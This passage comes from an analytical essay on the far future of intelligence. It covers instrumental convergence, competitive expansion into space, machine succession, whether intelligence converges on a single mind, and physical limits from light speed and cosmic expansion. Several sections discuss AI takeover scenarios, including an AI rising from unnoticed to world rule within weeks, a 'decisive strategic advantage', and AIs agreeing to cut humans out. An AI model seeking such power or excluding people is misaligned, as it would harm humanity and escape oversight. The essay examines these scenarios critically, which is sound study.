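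In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions an earlier step in the argument. The claim that resources promote a goal depends on what "promote" means, and he doubts that existing accounts of promotion support the dangerous conclusion. For example, buying a fleet of lorries makes milk more likely to arrive than doing nothing, but less likely to arrive soon than walking to the shop.

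Instrumental convergence therefore gives intelligence a direction only under certain conditions. An agent that wants as many paperclips, proofs or happy lives as possible always has a use for another galaxy. An agent with a limited goal has a use for one only if it values extra certainty and gives up almost nothing to get it. In both cases, the goal has to come from something other than the agent's intelligence, such as its designers or its training.

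### When copying decides what spreads

Competition could produce expansion even if most agents had modest goals and nobody planned it. Suppose each settlement of one kind founds two new settlements per generation, while each settlement of another kind founds three. If the faster kind starts as one settlement in 1,000, it will make up about 77 per cent of new settlements after 20 generations.

Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space in a 1998 paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons". Because nothing can travel faster than light, people behind the frontier of settlement have little control over those ahead. The frontier ends up belonging to the descendants of whoever travelled and multiplied fastest, whatever the first colonists wanted. These descendants would use up local resources to launch more colonists, much as fishermen may empty a sea that nobody owns.

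Selection of this kind favours intelligence only while its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Probes could likewise lose intelligence they no longer need. If a probe with a better mind takes 20 per cent more resources to build, the same resources will build only five-sixths as many, so the better mind must raise each probe's chance of success by at least a fifth to compensate. It might do so on a dangerous frontier, but perhaps not where conditions stay the same for a billion years.

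Bostrom described two bleak possibilities in a 2004 paper, "The Future of Human Evolution". In one, uploaded minds replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until nobody conscious is left. In the other, conscious beings survive but do nothing except work, because play, art and friendship would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Both worlds could contain very intelligent systems, but competition would decide what survived, and that might include nothing people value.

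This outcome isn't inevitable. Selection needs inherited differences, and machines could keep their goals the same for a very long time by checking every copy for errors. Agents who value something other than copying themselves can also imitate those who value copying. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation that wants happy lives could expand as fast as possible first and create those lives later, without slowing down much. Rivals could also agree to limit competition, although they would need a way to enforce the agreement across interstellar distances, perhaps through a singleton.

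### Civilisations that choose a steady state

The researchers Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett suggested in 2022 that advanced civilisations might give up growth. They started from research showing that wages, inventions and similar quantities in cities rise faster than population, with an exponent of about 1.15. If k is 1.15 in the growth model dI/dt = cI^k, and I is the size of a society, each tenfold increase takes 29 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the second takes 71 and the third 50, and the size becomes infinite after about 340 years.

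A real society would run out of resources first. It could postpone the crisis with major innovations, but each would have to come sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett argue that a planet-wide civilisation would eventually fail to keep up and collapse, unless it saw the danger and made stability its priority. This change, which they call "homeostatic awakening", would also help explain why we see no aliens, since a civilisation that doesn't grow is hard to detect.

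A steady state of this kind could be an attractor, because the society would deliberately correct disturbances. But the evidence for it is weak. The exponent comes mainly from comparing cities with one another, so it may not describe how a whole planet develops. Armstrong and Sandberg's objection to Smart also applies, since a steady civilisation would have to stop its dissenters from leaving.

### Whether people should welcome their successors

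Some technologists expect machines to take humanity's place. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 post in which Elon Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has no further function. In 2025 Musk wrote that this increasingly appeared to be humanity's role.

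The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that people should accept this and prepare for it. He set out his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no single authority or shared view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
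4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that digital intelligence or enhanced humans will inevitably take over. The fourth premise is the weakest, since an intelligent agent gains power only if it wants power or if competition favours agents that do. But even if all four premises are true, they establish only what will happen, not whether it would be good. Musk's 2014 post shows the difference, because he feared the prediction was correct and hoped it wasn't.

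An attractor isn't good just because things move towards it. In the logistic model, extinction becomes the attractor when conditions are bad enough, and nobody thinks a dying population ought to welcome it. If people couldn't prevent succession, they would have no duty either to prevent it or to bring it about. They might still be able to influence when it happened and what the successors were like.

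Richard Sutton therefore needs claims about value too. He suggests that people could see the machines as their offspring and take pride in them. He also describes the shift from self-replicating life to designed beings as one of the great stages in the history of the universe. But parents can be proud of a child without letting the child take what they own. Most parents also care what values their children have, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have inherited very little from us.

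A stronger argument is that preferring humans because of their species is prejudice. If machines could love, enjoy music and care about one another, it would be hard to explain why their lives mattered less than ours. But on this argument, a successor's value depends on what its life contains. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't entitle it to replace us, just as being cleverer doesn't entitle people to take other people's homes.

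### A universe with nobody to enjoy it

The machines might have no experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether a universe of such machines could contain anything of value. Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing could be good except in relation to some conscious being. G. E. Moore disagreed in 1903, asking readers to compare a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see. He thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. On Moore's view, unconscious machines could make the cosmos better by filling it with beautiful structures or proofs, though the value would lie in the beauty of what they made rather than in the machines themselves.

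Some philosophers think getting what you want is good for you in itself. If unconscious machines can have desires in the relevant sense, a universe of successful paperclip makers might contain an enormous amount of good. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the theory, or to think that desires matter only when someone feels them.

Intelligent machines might also be conscious. Pearce criticises the assumption that consciousness becomes more intense as intelligence increases. Our most intense experiences, such as agony and panic, are among the oldest in evolution, while abstract thought hardly feels like anything. If he is right, making a mind more intelligent may not make its experience any richer. Conscious machines could also suffer, and a cosmos full of suffering would be worse than an empty one.

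This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts the exclusivity claim and thinks the end state would be worth reaching. If only conscious lives matter and the machines aren't conscious, the end state contains nothing that matters. If the machines' happiness, love or art makes the end state good, then something besides intelligence matters.

We have little reason to hand the universe over to machines before we know whether they can be conscious. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of space puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. If we spent a thousand years on the question, we would therefore lose about one in five million of those galaxies.

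## Whether growth in intelligence ends in a single mind

Humanity's successors might be one machine or billions of them. The claim that the end state is a single mind requires some process that reduces many minds to one. One machine might outgrow all the others, or rivals might fuse into a single agent. Treaties and conquest could also end competition, but they lead more naturally to a singleton (a single top-level authority, possibly over many minds) than to one mind.

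### A leader that nobody catches

I. J. Good wrote about a machine that designs better machines, but he gave no reason to think other machines would stay behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky offered one in 2008, when he debated the subject with Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, while Yudkowsky expected a very sudden one.

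Yudkowsky starts from what he calls a protected level, the part of a process that improves other things but is itself left largely unchanged. Natural selection shapes animals, but animals hardly ever change how natural selection works. Scientists improve their tools and theories, but their brains stay the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no protected level, so each gain in its ability to improve itself would help with the next one. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky thought a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to ruling the world within a few weeks, mostly by working on itself, so rivals would have little time to notice or respond.

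Yudkowsky answers the objection that improvements get harder by pointing to human evolution. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. He concedes that this is reasoning by analogy. The argument also supports only rapid growth in general, while the claim that growth ends in a single mind requires one machine to grow much faster than the rest.

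Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the lead that such a machine would need a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. Whether any project gets one depends on how long the rise to superintelligence takes compared with the gaps between projects. Countries acquired nuclear weapons years or decades apart. If AI projects are similarly spread out and the rise takes days, the leader will finish its rise before any other project begins its own. If the rise takes decades, several projects will be at similar stages. Bostrom thinks a rise lasting anything from minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades.

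Hanson accepts that AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, but doubts that one project could far outgrow all the others. Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the world's ability to improve software. Even if its ability doubles every month while everyone else's doubles every year, it needs about eleven months to match the rest of the world. Hanson asks what would let it grow twelve times as fast as people who are also trying their best. The project could protect its discoveries by keeping them secret, but it would earn less from them.

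Hanson traces the disagreement to two kinds of improvement. The "content" of a system is its many small, separable features, and its "architecture" is the few features that shape the whole. Developers can sell, copy and share content, so if progress comes mostly from better content, the whole industry advances together. Deep insights into architecture might put one project far ahead of the rest. Twenty insights that each doubled a project's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, but Hanson thinks even that would be nowhere near enough. He also sees no evidence that AI research contains such a dense series of insights.

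Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2017, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records, after the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design can replace much accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that one game is weak evidence about systems that need many different abilities. Language models have since given each of them some support. One general method now covers a very wide range of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of these models, in 2017, and Google's rivals adopted it, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

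### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a follower traces the same growth curve as the leader, four months later. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower, even though the absolute gap between them keeps growing.

The ratio does change if growth is faster than exponential. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/(time left), where the time left runs to the date at which the equation becomes infinite. The follower's date is four months after the leader's, so if the leader has s months left, it is (s + 4)/s times as capable:

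| Leader's time left | Leader's capability (follower = 1) |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 5 |
| 1 day | about 120 |

This is the general growth model with k = 2. With k = 0.5, the percentage lead shrinks instead. If both start at level 1 and c is 1 per year, a four-month head start puts the leader about 23 per cent ahead when the follower has been growing for a year, and 6 per cent ahead after ten years.

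The table assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If leaks and imitation cut the delay to one month, then when the leader has one month left, it is twice as capable as the follower instead of five times. If resources set the same ceiling for both, the leader slows as it approaches the ceiling, and the follower soon catches up. Even very steep growth therefore gives the leader only a temporary advantage, unless it uses the time to stop the follower.

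So far, leads among AI models have been short. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 topped its capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

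Even models that anyone can download are not far behind the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average delay since January 2026 at four months. The gap was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch study in October 2025 had found a delay of three months.

This supports Hanson's picture of the industry as it is now. But a four-month delay that is harmless under one growth curve could be decisive under another, so we can't infer from the record what it would mean during an intelligence explosion. A ranking of released models would also miss the lead of any company that kept its best model to itself.

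There is also no agreed ratio at which a lead becomes decisive. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, says that Bostrom means the kind of intelligence that solves practical problems and shapes the future, and that an AI with enough of it need not be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage over humanity. This is reasonable, but if we define intelligence partly by its power over the future, we can't use it to explain why the more intelligent side wins.

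A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls taking over the world "a two-place function" because it depends on both the machine and how people and other AI systems respond. The leader must also want to take over. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to conquer the world. Even people who fear superintelligence disagree about whether one system would race ahead of the rest. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the same book by someone who shares the general worry, says the intelligence explosion is probably the most controversial premise among such people.

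### Rivals that merge

Rivals of similar strength could end their competition by becoming one agent. They would build a successor with a compromise goal, hand over everything they own and shut themselves down. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 suggests what the goal would look like. If the rivals and the successor all maximise expected value, and the successor never goes against a preference that both rivals share, its goal is a weighted sum of theirs:

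U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

Here U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome satisfies rivals A and B, and w is the weight that A can bargain for.

Suppose A gets 80 per cent of what it wants from nearby galaxies and 20 per cent from distant ones, while B's interests are the reverse. If they go to war, each has an even chance of winning and the fighting destroys 30 per cent of everything, so each can expect 35 per cent of what it wants. A successor that weights their goals equally would use the nearby galaxies for A's purposes and the distant ones for B's, fulfilling 80 per cent of each goal.

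A treaty could divide the galaxies in the same way without anyone shutting down, so merging is worthwhile only if treaties are unreliable or take a lot of resources to enforce. Hanson thinks people cooperate on the largest scale because war destroys the resources they are fighting over and because institutions such as property rights enforce agreements. He expects AIs to need the same institutions. But Yudkowsky thinks those institutions work partly because people have a sense of honour, and that completely selfish agents would have to devote far more resources to policing one another. If he is right, selfish machines have more to gain from merging than people do.

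Merging doesn't remove the need for trust, though. It concentrates the need into the time when the rivals hand over power. Each has to verify several things:

- The successor has the agreed goal and will keep it. The rivals could design it together and inspect every part, so they wouldn't need to read each other's minds. But today's language models consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read a goal from them. The successor would have to be much easier to understand.
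- Neither side has kept anything back. The self-copying part of a probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's main design weighs 30 grams, so a rival could hide what it needs to start again almost anywhere.
- Neither side is bluffing about its strength, because a stronger rival can demand a larger weight.

The side that gives up its weapons first is at the other's mercy, so the handover has to happen in small steps or all at once.

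If merging were easy and reliable, it could spread. Two rivals that merged would be stronger than any one of the others, which would then have a reason to merge too or join them. This is probably the best argument that separate minds tend toward unity, because it applies to many starting points and doesn't require an early leader. But an agent that wants to exist for its own sake, or to do its work itself, would lose something it values by shutting down to merge. The others might also form a defensive alliance, as weaker states often have, and remain separate.

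### One authority over many minds

A world with an enforced treaty between all its machines would be a singleton, but the machines would still be separate minds. Conquest doesn't automatically produce a single mind either. Conquerors usually rule other people instead of absorbing them, and a machine might find its former rivals more useful intact.

Even if the winner destroyed every other mind, it would still have to remain a single mind. If it ran a million copies of itself, they would start with the same beliefs and aims but learn different things. They would remain one mind only if they kept sharing what they learned and acting on it together, which becomes harder as the distance between them grows.

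Whether there is one mind or many may matter less to people than it seems. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave one another behind than that they won't leave humans behind. AIs that didn't care about people could agree to cut humans out of the system. Hanson replied that they would then be attacking the institutions that kept the peace between the AIs. History gives him only limited support, because laws can keep the peace within a group without protecting outsiders. Colonial powers, for example, often protected settlers' property while taking land from the people already living there.

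### Intelligence that grows like a city

Some researchers think the idea of one supreme mind misunderstands how intelligence grows. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that earlier leaps came from new kinds of social groups, not better individual brains:

- Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups.
- Language allowed each generation to build on what earlier ones knew.
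- Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the whole economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

They expect intelligence to grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind". The next leap would involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, in groups that form and dissolve as needed. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the task and then combine the results.

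The historical argument is weaker than its proponents suggest. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, a considerable improvement in the individual. Yudkowsky suggests trying to teach chimpanzees to test ideas by experiment, to see how much depends on the brain. The link between brain size and group size is also disputed. A 2017 analysis of more than 140 primate species by Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

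People may also depend on groups because of limits that machines don't share. A person can't add memory to their own brain, and teaching someone else a profession takes years. A machine can gain memory and copy skills directly. The past therefore shows that social groups are one way to become more intelligent, but not that they are the only way for machines.

A city can also have a single ruler. Paris grew through many separate decisions under kings who claimed absolute power. Evans and colleagues seem aware of this danger, because they want AI systems with different values to check one another, much as the branches of the American government do. If plurality followed from the nature of intelligence, nobody would need to design institutions to protect it. They may be right that a plural future is more likely or better, but their claim that the single titanic mind is "almost certainly wrong"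 goes beyond their evidence.

### Voices inside one model

Part of that evidence comes from an experiment in which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also took part. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. Another language model then searched the written steps for signs of conversation. After allowing for the problem and the length of the text, Kim and colleagues found these signs more often in the reasoning models than in closely related chat models. The increases in percentage points were:

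| Sign of conversation | DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B over Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions followed by answers | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Changes of perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciling opposed views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

These differences could be a by-product of better reasoning, so Kim and colleagues also altered a model's internal activity directly. Using a tool that splits the activity of a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 into 32,768 features, they chose one that is linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and active mostly in conversation. The model then attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised the share of correct answers from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered the share to 23.8 per cent.

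In a further test, they trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and its output increasingly included questions to itself and objections to its own suggestions. A version first trained on dialogues reached 38 per cent after 40 training steps, against 28 per cent for one first trained on monologues. In a second model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. But the first model eventually caught up with its dialogue-trained version without any such preliminary training.

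The results show that a conversational style can help small models reason, but not that a society is doing the reasoning. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle. Countdown mostly requires trying a sum, checking it and trying another, which a person working alone also does. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether such text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion.

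A single model's reasoning looks like one mind by the definition used here, because every "voice" comes from the same trained network, can read everything the others have written and works towards the same answer. Evans and colleagues are right that thinking can have a social structure, but a single superintelligence could have that structure too.

Separate copies of a model may not add much variety either. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, let ten copies of the same small model discuss difficult mathematics and science questions over three rounds. The copies adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the right answer was present but lost the vote on 32 per cent of problems. Discussion also required processing 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as letting each copy recheck its own work, and its accuracy was equal or lower.

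Bertalanič and Fortuna tested only small models without assigned roles, and other experiments have had better results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveys studies in which models answer more accurately when they criticise one another. A model that reviews its own work can become more confident in a mistake, while an opponent may steer it towards a different answer. One successful method, ReConcile, uses a round-table discussion among different models.

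A group therefore seems to benefit most when its members really differ, but contact can make them more alike. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites experiments in which populations of AI agents developed shared conventions and collective biases without central control. A society of machines could come to hold the same opinions without merging into a single mind. It would still contain many thinkers, like Teilhard's union of persons who remain distinct, but they would do little to protect against a mistake they all shared.

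### Networks of limited agents

*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes a future in which people, machines and mixed organisations continue to hold many different worldviews, each made of parts that its holders can replace or exchange. They have no state or world government above them. They form temporary coalitions, as contributors to open-source software do, and can also choose not to cooperate. Veitas and Weinbaum think such a society would cope better with rapid and unpredictable change than one with a fixed hierarchy.

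Veitas and Weinbaum's vision depends on abundance, since they expect technology to free agents from competing for limited resources. That could work for agents with modest needs, but an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible never has enough matter, and one such agent could bring competition back for everyone. Their society would need some way to restrain it, and a power able to restrain any agent would be close to a singleton.

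A proposal from Google DeepMind requires less optimism because it is based on cost. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a network of agents that each lack this ability. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company documents, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigns the work and combines the results.

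They argue that using the most powerful model for everything would waste money. Suppose that model costs £10 per task, while a specialist costs £1 and succeeds four times in five. Sending every task to the specialist first, and only the failures to the powerful model, costs an average of £3 per task. Cost could therefore remain a reason to use a network even if one model could do everything. Their other reason, that no single model has all the necessary skills, may weaken as models improve. When they wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but the best systems now can.

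An intelligence that starts as a network could still become unified later. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one model, and that a coordinator could deal with each directly, without the layers of management that human organisations need. They also suggest that a group of agents can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members, as a corporation can. If so, the network might become one mind while its members remain separate minds.

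If many agents began to form a single mind, people might not notice at first. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. They call these clusters "intelligence cores" and think the clusters might form even without a central coordinator.

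## Whether one mind could hold together and last

If a network of machines on Earth did become one mind, its parts could still hear from one another within a fraction of a second. They would have to wait longer as the mind spread through space, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose that each part completes a billion steps of calculation per second, which is slow for a present-day chip:

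| Distance | Time for one signal | Steps a part completes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Across an Earth-sized computer | 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10^7 |
| Sun to Earth | 8 minutes | 5 × 10^11 |
| Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 3 × 10^21 |

The parts count as one mind only if they share what they learn and act on it together. If a part of a galactic mind acted on its own conclusions, its beliefs would soon differ from those of distant parts, and the galaxy would contain many minds. It could instead wait for the others, but then it would be idle almost all the time. If no part may get more than a million steps ahead of the rest, the whole mind can be only about 300 kilometres wide. Anders Sandberg studied planet-sized computers, or "Jupiter brains", in 1999 and counted signal delay among the basic limits on their design.

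A defender can reply that a mind may think slowly. A signal takes roughly a hundredth of a second to cross a human brain, and a person is still a single thinker. A galactic mind whose parts took one step every 100,000 years would be just as closely knit, but it would do little thinking. Signals could cross it only a billion times in 100 trillion years, about the longest that stars might go on forming, while they can cross a brain that many times in four months. Every part would also have to keep to the slow pace, because a part that ran faster could plan for 100,000 years before any sign of this reached the far side of the galaxy.

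The mind could instead stay small and run the galaxy through mindless machines. Physics allows so much calculation per kilogram that one planet-sized computer might be enough. But a machine at the nearest star that met something unexpected would wait more than eight years for instructions, and one across the galaxy would wait 200,000 years. Machines that follow simple rules would sometimes fail in that time, and any clever enough to cope alone would be additional minds.

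### Galaxies that lose touch

Signals within one galaxy are slow but can still arrive. Between distant galaxies, contact will eventually become impossible if dark energy stays constant. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that about 150 billion years from now, light leaving the Local Group, which is the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies held together by gravity, will no longer be able to reach even the nearest neighbouring group. Two earlier estimates were 100 and 175 billion years. Every other group is moving away from ours, and in the long run the distances between groups will double every 12 billion years. Other groups will become isolated at about the same time as ours.

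Light that leaves the Earth today can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, a region of about 20 billion galaxies. A reply can get back to Earth only from within half that distance, so a ship that travels further can never report home. This smaller region has an eighth of the volume and contains about 2 billion galaxies.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much conversation is possible. He treats the distance that light can still travel, about 16.6 billion light-years by his figures, as a budget. A ship moving at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of the budget to found a colony at distance R, and each message between the colony and home uses up R. The colony can therefore exchange n messages with home if

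R/v + nR = 16.6

The share of the final civilisation that can exchange at least n messages is 1/(1 + vn)³. For three speeds of expansion, this gives:

| Speed | Can never signal home | Can signal home and get a reply | Can exchange at least ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 70% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 83% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 87% | 3.8% | 0.08% |

Spreading faster reaches more galaxies but leaves a larger share of them out of touch. Even NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, could exchange only about 2,770 messages with us in the whole of the future. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70. Each message could contain an entire library, but each side could respond to the other only a limited number of times.

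A cosmos full of intelligence would therefore break up. If every group of galaxies were the size of ours, the 20 billion galaxies now within reach would end up as about 360 million islands. A civilisation that valued unity could try to bring matter together before the islands separated. Ord gives 2 billion galaxies as a generous upper limit on what it could collect in one place. Moving to an existing cluster such as Virgo, which has about 1,000 galaxies, would be easier. Either way, a civilisation that wanted to remain a single mind would have to give up at least seven-eighths of the matter within reach.

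All this depends on dark energy. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) points out that conclusions about which events can still influence each other might change if the density of dark energy varies. But small variations would not help much. According to Ord, the number of reachable galaxies stays finite as long as w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, lies between −1 and −1/3. If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating without a collapse, messages could continue for ever but would take longer and longer to arrive.

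### Shared goals in place of contact

Colonies that can't talk to each other might still pursue a common aim. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could make it possible to "lock in" a set of values for an extremely long time. Machines can store their goals digitally, keep many copies and repair any copy that has changed.

Error correction can make stored data extremely reliable. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a century, and every century the machines compare all the copies and restore the majority value. The chance that the majority is wrong in any given century is about 3 in a million with three copies, and about 3.5 in 10^28 with 21. If 10^15 bits are enough to write down a civilisation's goals, the chance of any wrong bit after a trillion years with 21 copies is about 1 in 300.

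This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Voting does not protect against a design flaw that all the copies share or an argument that persuades all of them. Founding each new colony also creates another chance for the goals to change. If settlers advance in steps of 10 million light-years, a colony 13 billion light-years away is 1,300 steps from home. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lasting change at each step, only 27 per cent of the colonies at that distance would have the original goals. Probes launched directly from the Sun would avoid this problem, because the goals would have to survive only one journey.

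Even minds with perfect copies of the same goal can disagree about what to do. American judges all work from the same written constitution and still disagree about what it requires. Suppose two colonies both want to fill their galaxies with happy lives, but one concludes that digital minds can be happy and the other that only animals can. They would build very different worlds, and once they were isolated, neither could correct the other. After about two trillion years, the expansion of space will have stretched even the most energetic light from other galaxy groups beyond detection, so each colony will know of the others only from its records. Lock-in could give the colonies a common purpose without making them a single mind.

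Ord thinks that if a civilisation's values drifted far enough, we might say that new civilisations had replaced it. He also points out that contact has dangers, since a war or an ideology can spread from one outpost to the rest. Isolation prevents this, so although it rules out a single cosmic mind, it makes it more likely that some minds survive.

A civilisation can expand without shared goals. A superintelligence that gathered distant resources only for its home planet, as Bostrom imagined, would have no use for colonies that can't signal home. Olson concludes that it would leave up to seven-eighths of the volume it could reach unsettled. But if each colony has its own reason to settle the next galaxy, expansion continues however much those reasons change along the way. The civilisation that spreads furthest may therefore have no common aim.

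### Tipler's way round the limit

Tipler himself says that the speed of light rules out a galaxy-wide government. He expects intelligent life to consume matter like a horde of locusts, with no such government to stop it. Even if one existed, he adds, it would have to permit the consumption because life needs the energy to survive.

His argument works against a government that issues orders from a capital. If a rebellion began 100,000 light-years away, the government would learn of it 100,000 years later, and its forces would need at least another 100,000 years to arrive. But a government could place enforcers with the same fixed rules in every star system in advance. If lock-in is reliable, a galaxy could have one highest authority, and so be a singleton, even though it could not be a single mind.

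In Tipler's final state, light can circle the collapsing universe without end. This removes the limit on contact, as a lasting cosmic mind would need, but the mind's parts would still think much faster than they could communicate. The universe shrinks by a factor of about 70 during one circuit of light, and in his model the total amount of information processed increases by the square of that, or about 4,900 times. By the end of each circuit, almost all the thinking that had ever taken place would have happened since the circuit began, so the gap between what the parts know and what they have shared would keep growing.

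### What no mind inside the universe can know

A sufficiently intelligent colony that couldn't communicate with the others might still be able to predict what they were doing. Tipler goes further and expects that, by the end of the universe, life will have stored all the information that exists. The physicist David Wolpert has proved that some knowledge of this kind is impossible.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) describes observing, predicting and remembering alike as setting up a device to deal with a yes-or-no question about the world, which the device then answers, rightly or wrongly. He calls any such device an inference device. It can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?"

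Wolpert's first impossibility result is that every device fails on at least one yes-or-no question. One such question is "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If the device answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". The question concerns a physical fact, such as what appears on a screen, which a nearby observer could easily read.

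More computing power would not help. The result holds even in a deterministic universe, and even if the programmers give the device the correct answer in advance. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that it would hold even if signals could travel faster than light or machines could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. It therefore applies to any superintelligence, and to memory as well as prediction. A mind inside the universe can't have a guaranteed answer to every question about the universe, because those questions can be about the mind itself.

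The theorem allows a mind to know a great deal. Wolpert shows that for any single quantity, some device could infer it. A mind might know the position of every star and fail only on questions that involve its own answers. That failure rules out strict omniscience, but it would hardly limit what a civilisation could build.

Wolpert's second result concerns a stronger kind of device, called a strong inference device. Roughly speaking, it can reproduce the answer that another device would give to any question, much as a universal computer can run any program that another computer can run. No two devices can do this to each other, and he concludes that a universe can contain at most one device of the strongest kind.

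This doesn't establish the unity claim, because "at most one" allows for none, and one such device could exist alongside billions of lesser minds. The result does show that two colonies can't do without contact by each predicting the other perfectly. In practice their predictions would fail much sooner, because each colony would keep learning local facts that the other had no way to discover.

### Dyson's plan for endless thought

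A mind that stayed on one island of galaxies would avoid these problems of distance, but it would still need energy. In 1979 Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think for ever on a finite supply. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, set out his scheme before they criticise it:

1. Dyson assumes that consciousness depends on how a thing is organised and not on what it is made of. Life can then move into whatever material works best in the cold.
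2. A creature that lives at half the temperature does everything at half the speed. Each process also takes half the energy, so the creature needs only a quarter of the power. It has half as many thoughts per year, but each joule pays for twice as many.
3. The creature has to get rid of its waste heat. Halving the temperature cuts the heat it produces to a quarter, but cuts the most it can radiate to an eighth. If it keeps cooling, it will eventually produce more heat than it can lose.
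4. The creature therefore hibernates. It goes on radiating while it sleeps, and spends a smaller and smaller share of its time awake.

Suppose that the temperature falls as t^(−p), where t is time, and that the share of time spent awake falls in the same proportion. The total amount of thought is then ∫ t^(−2p) dt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2. The total energy used is ∫ t^(−3p) dt, which is finite if p is more than 1/3. Any value between the two works. With p = 0.4, and starting at t = 1, the figures are:

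| Time | Temperature (start = 1) | Share of time awake | Thought so far (relative units) | Energy used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 1/100 | 1% | 45 | 90% |
| 10^10 | 1/10,000 | 0.01% | 495 | 99% |
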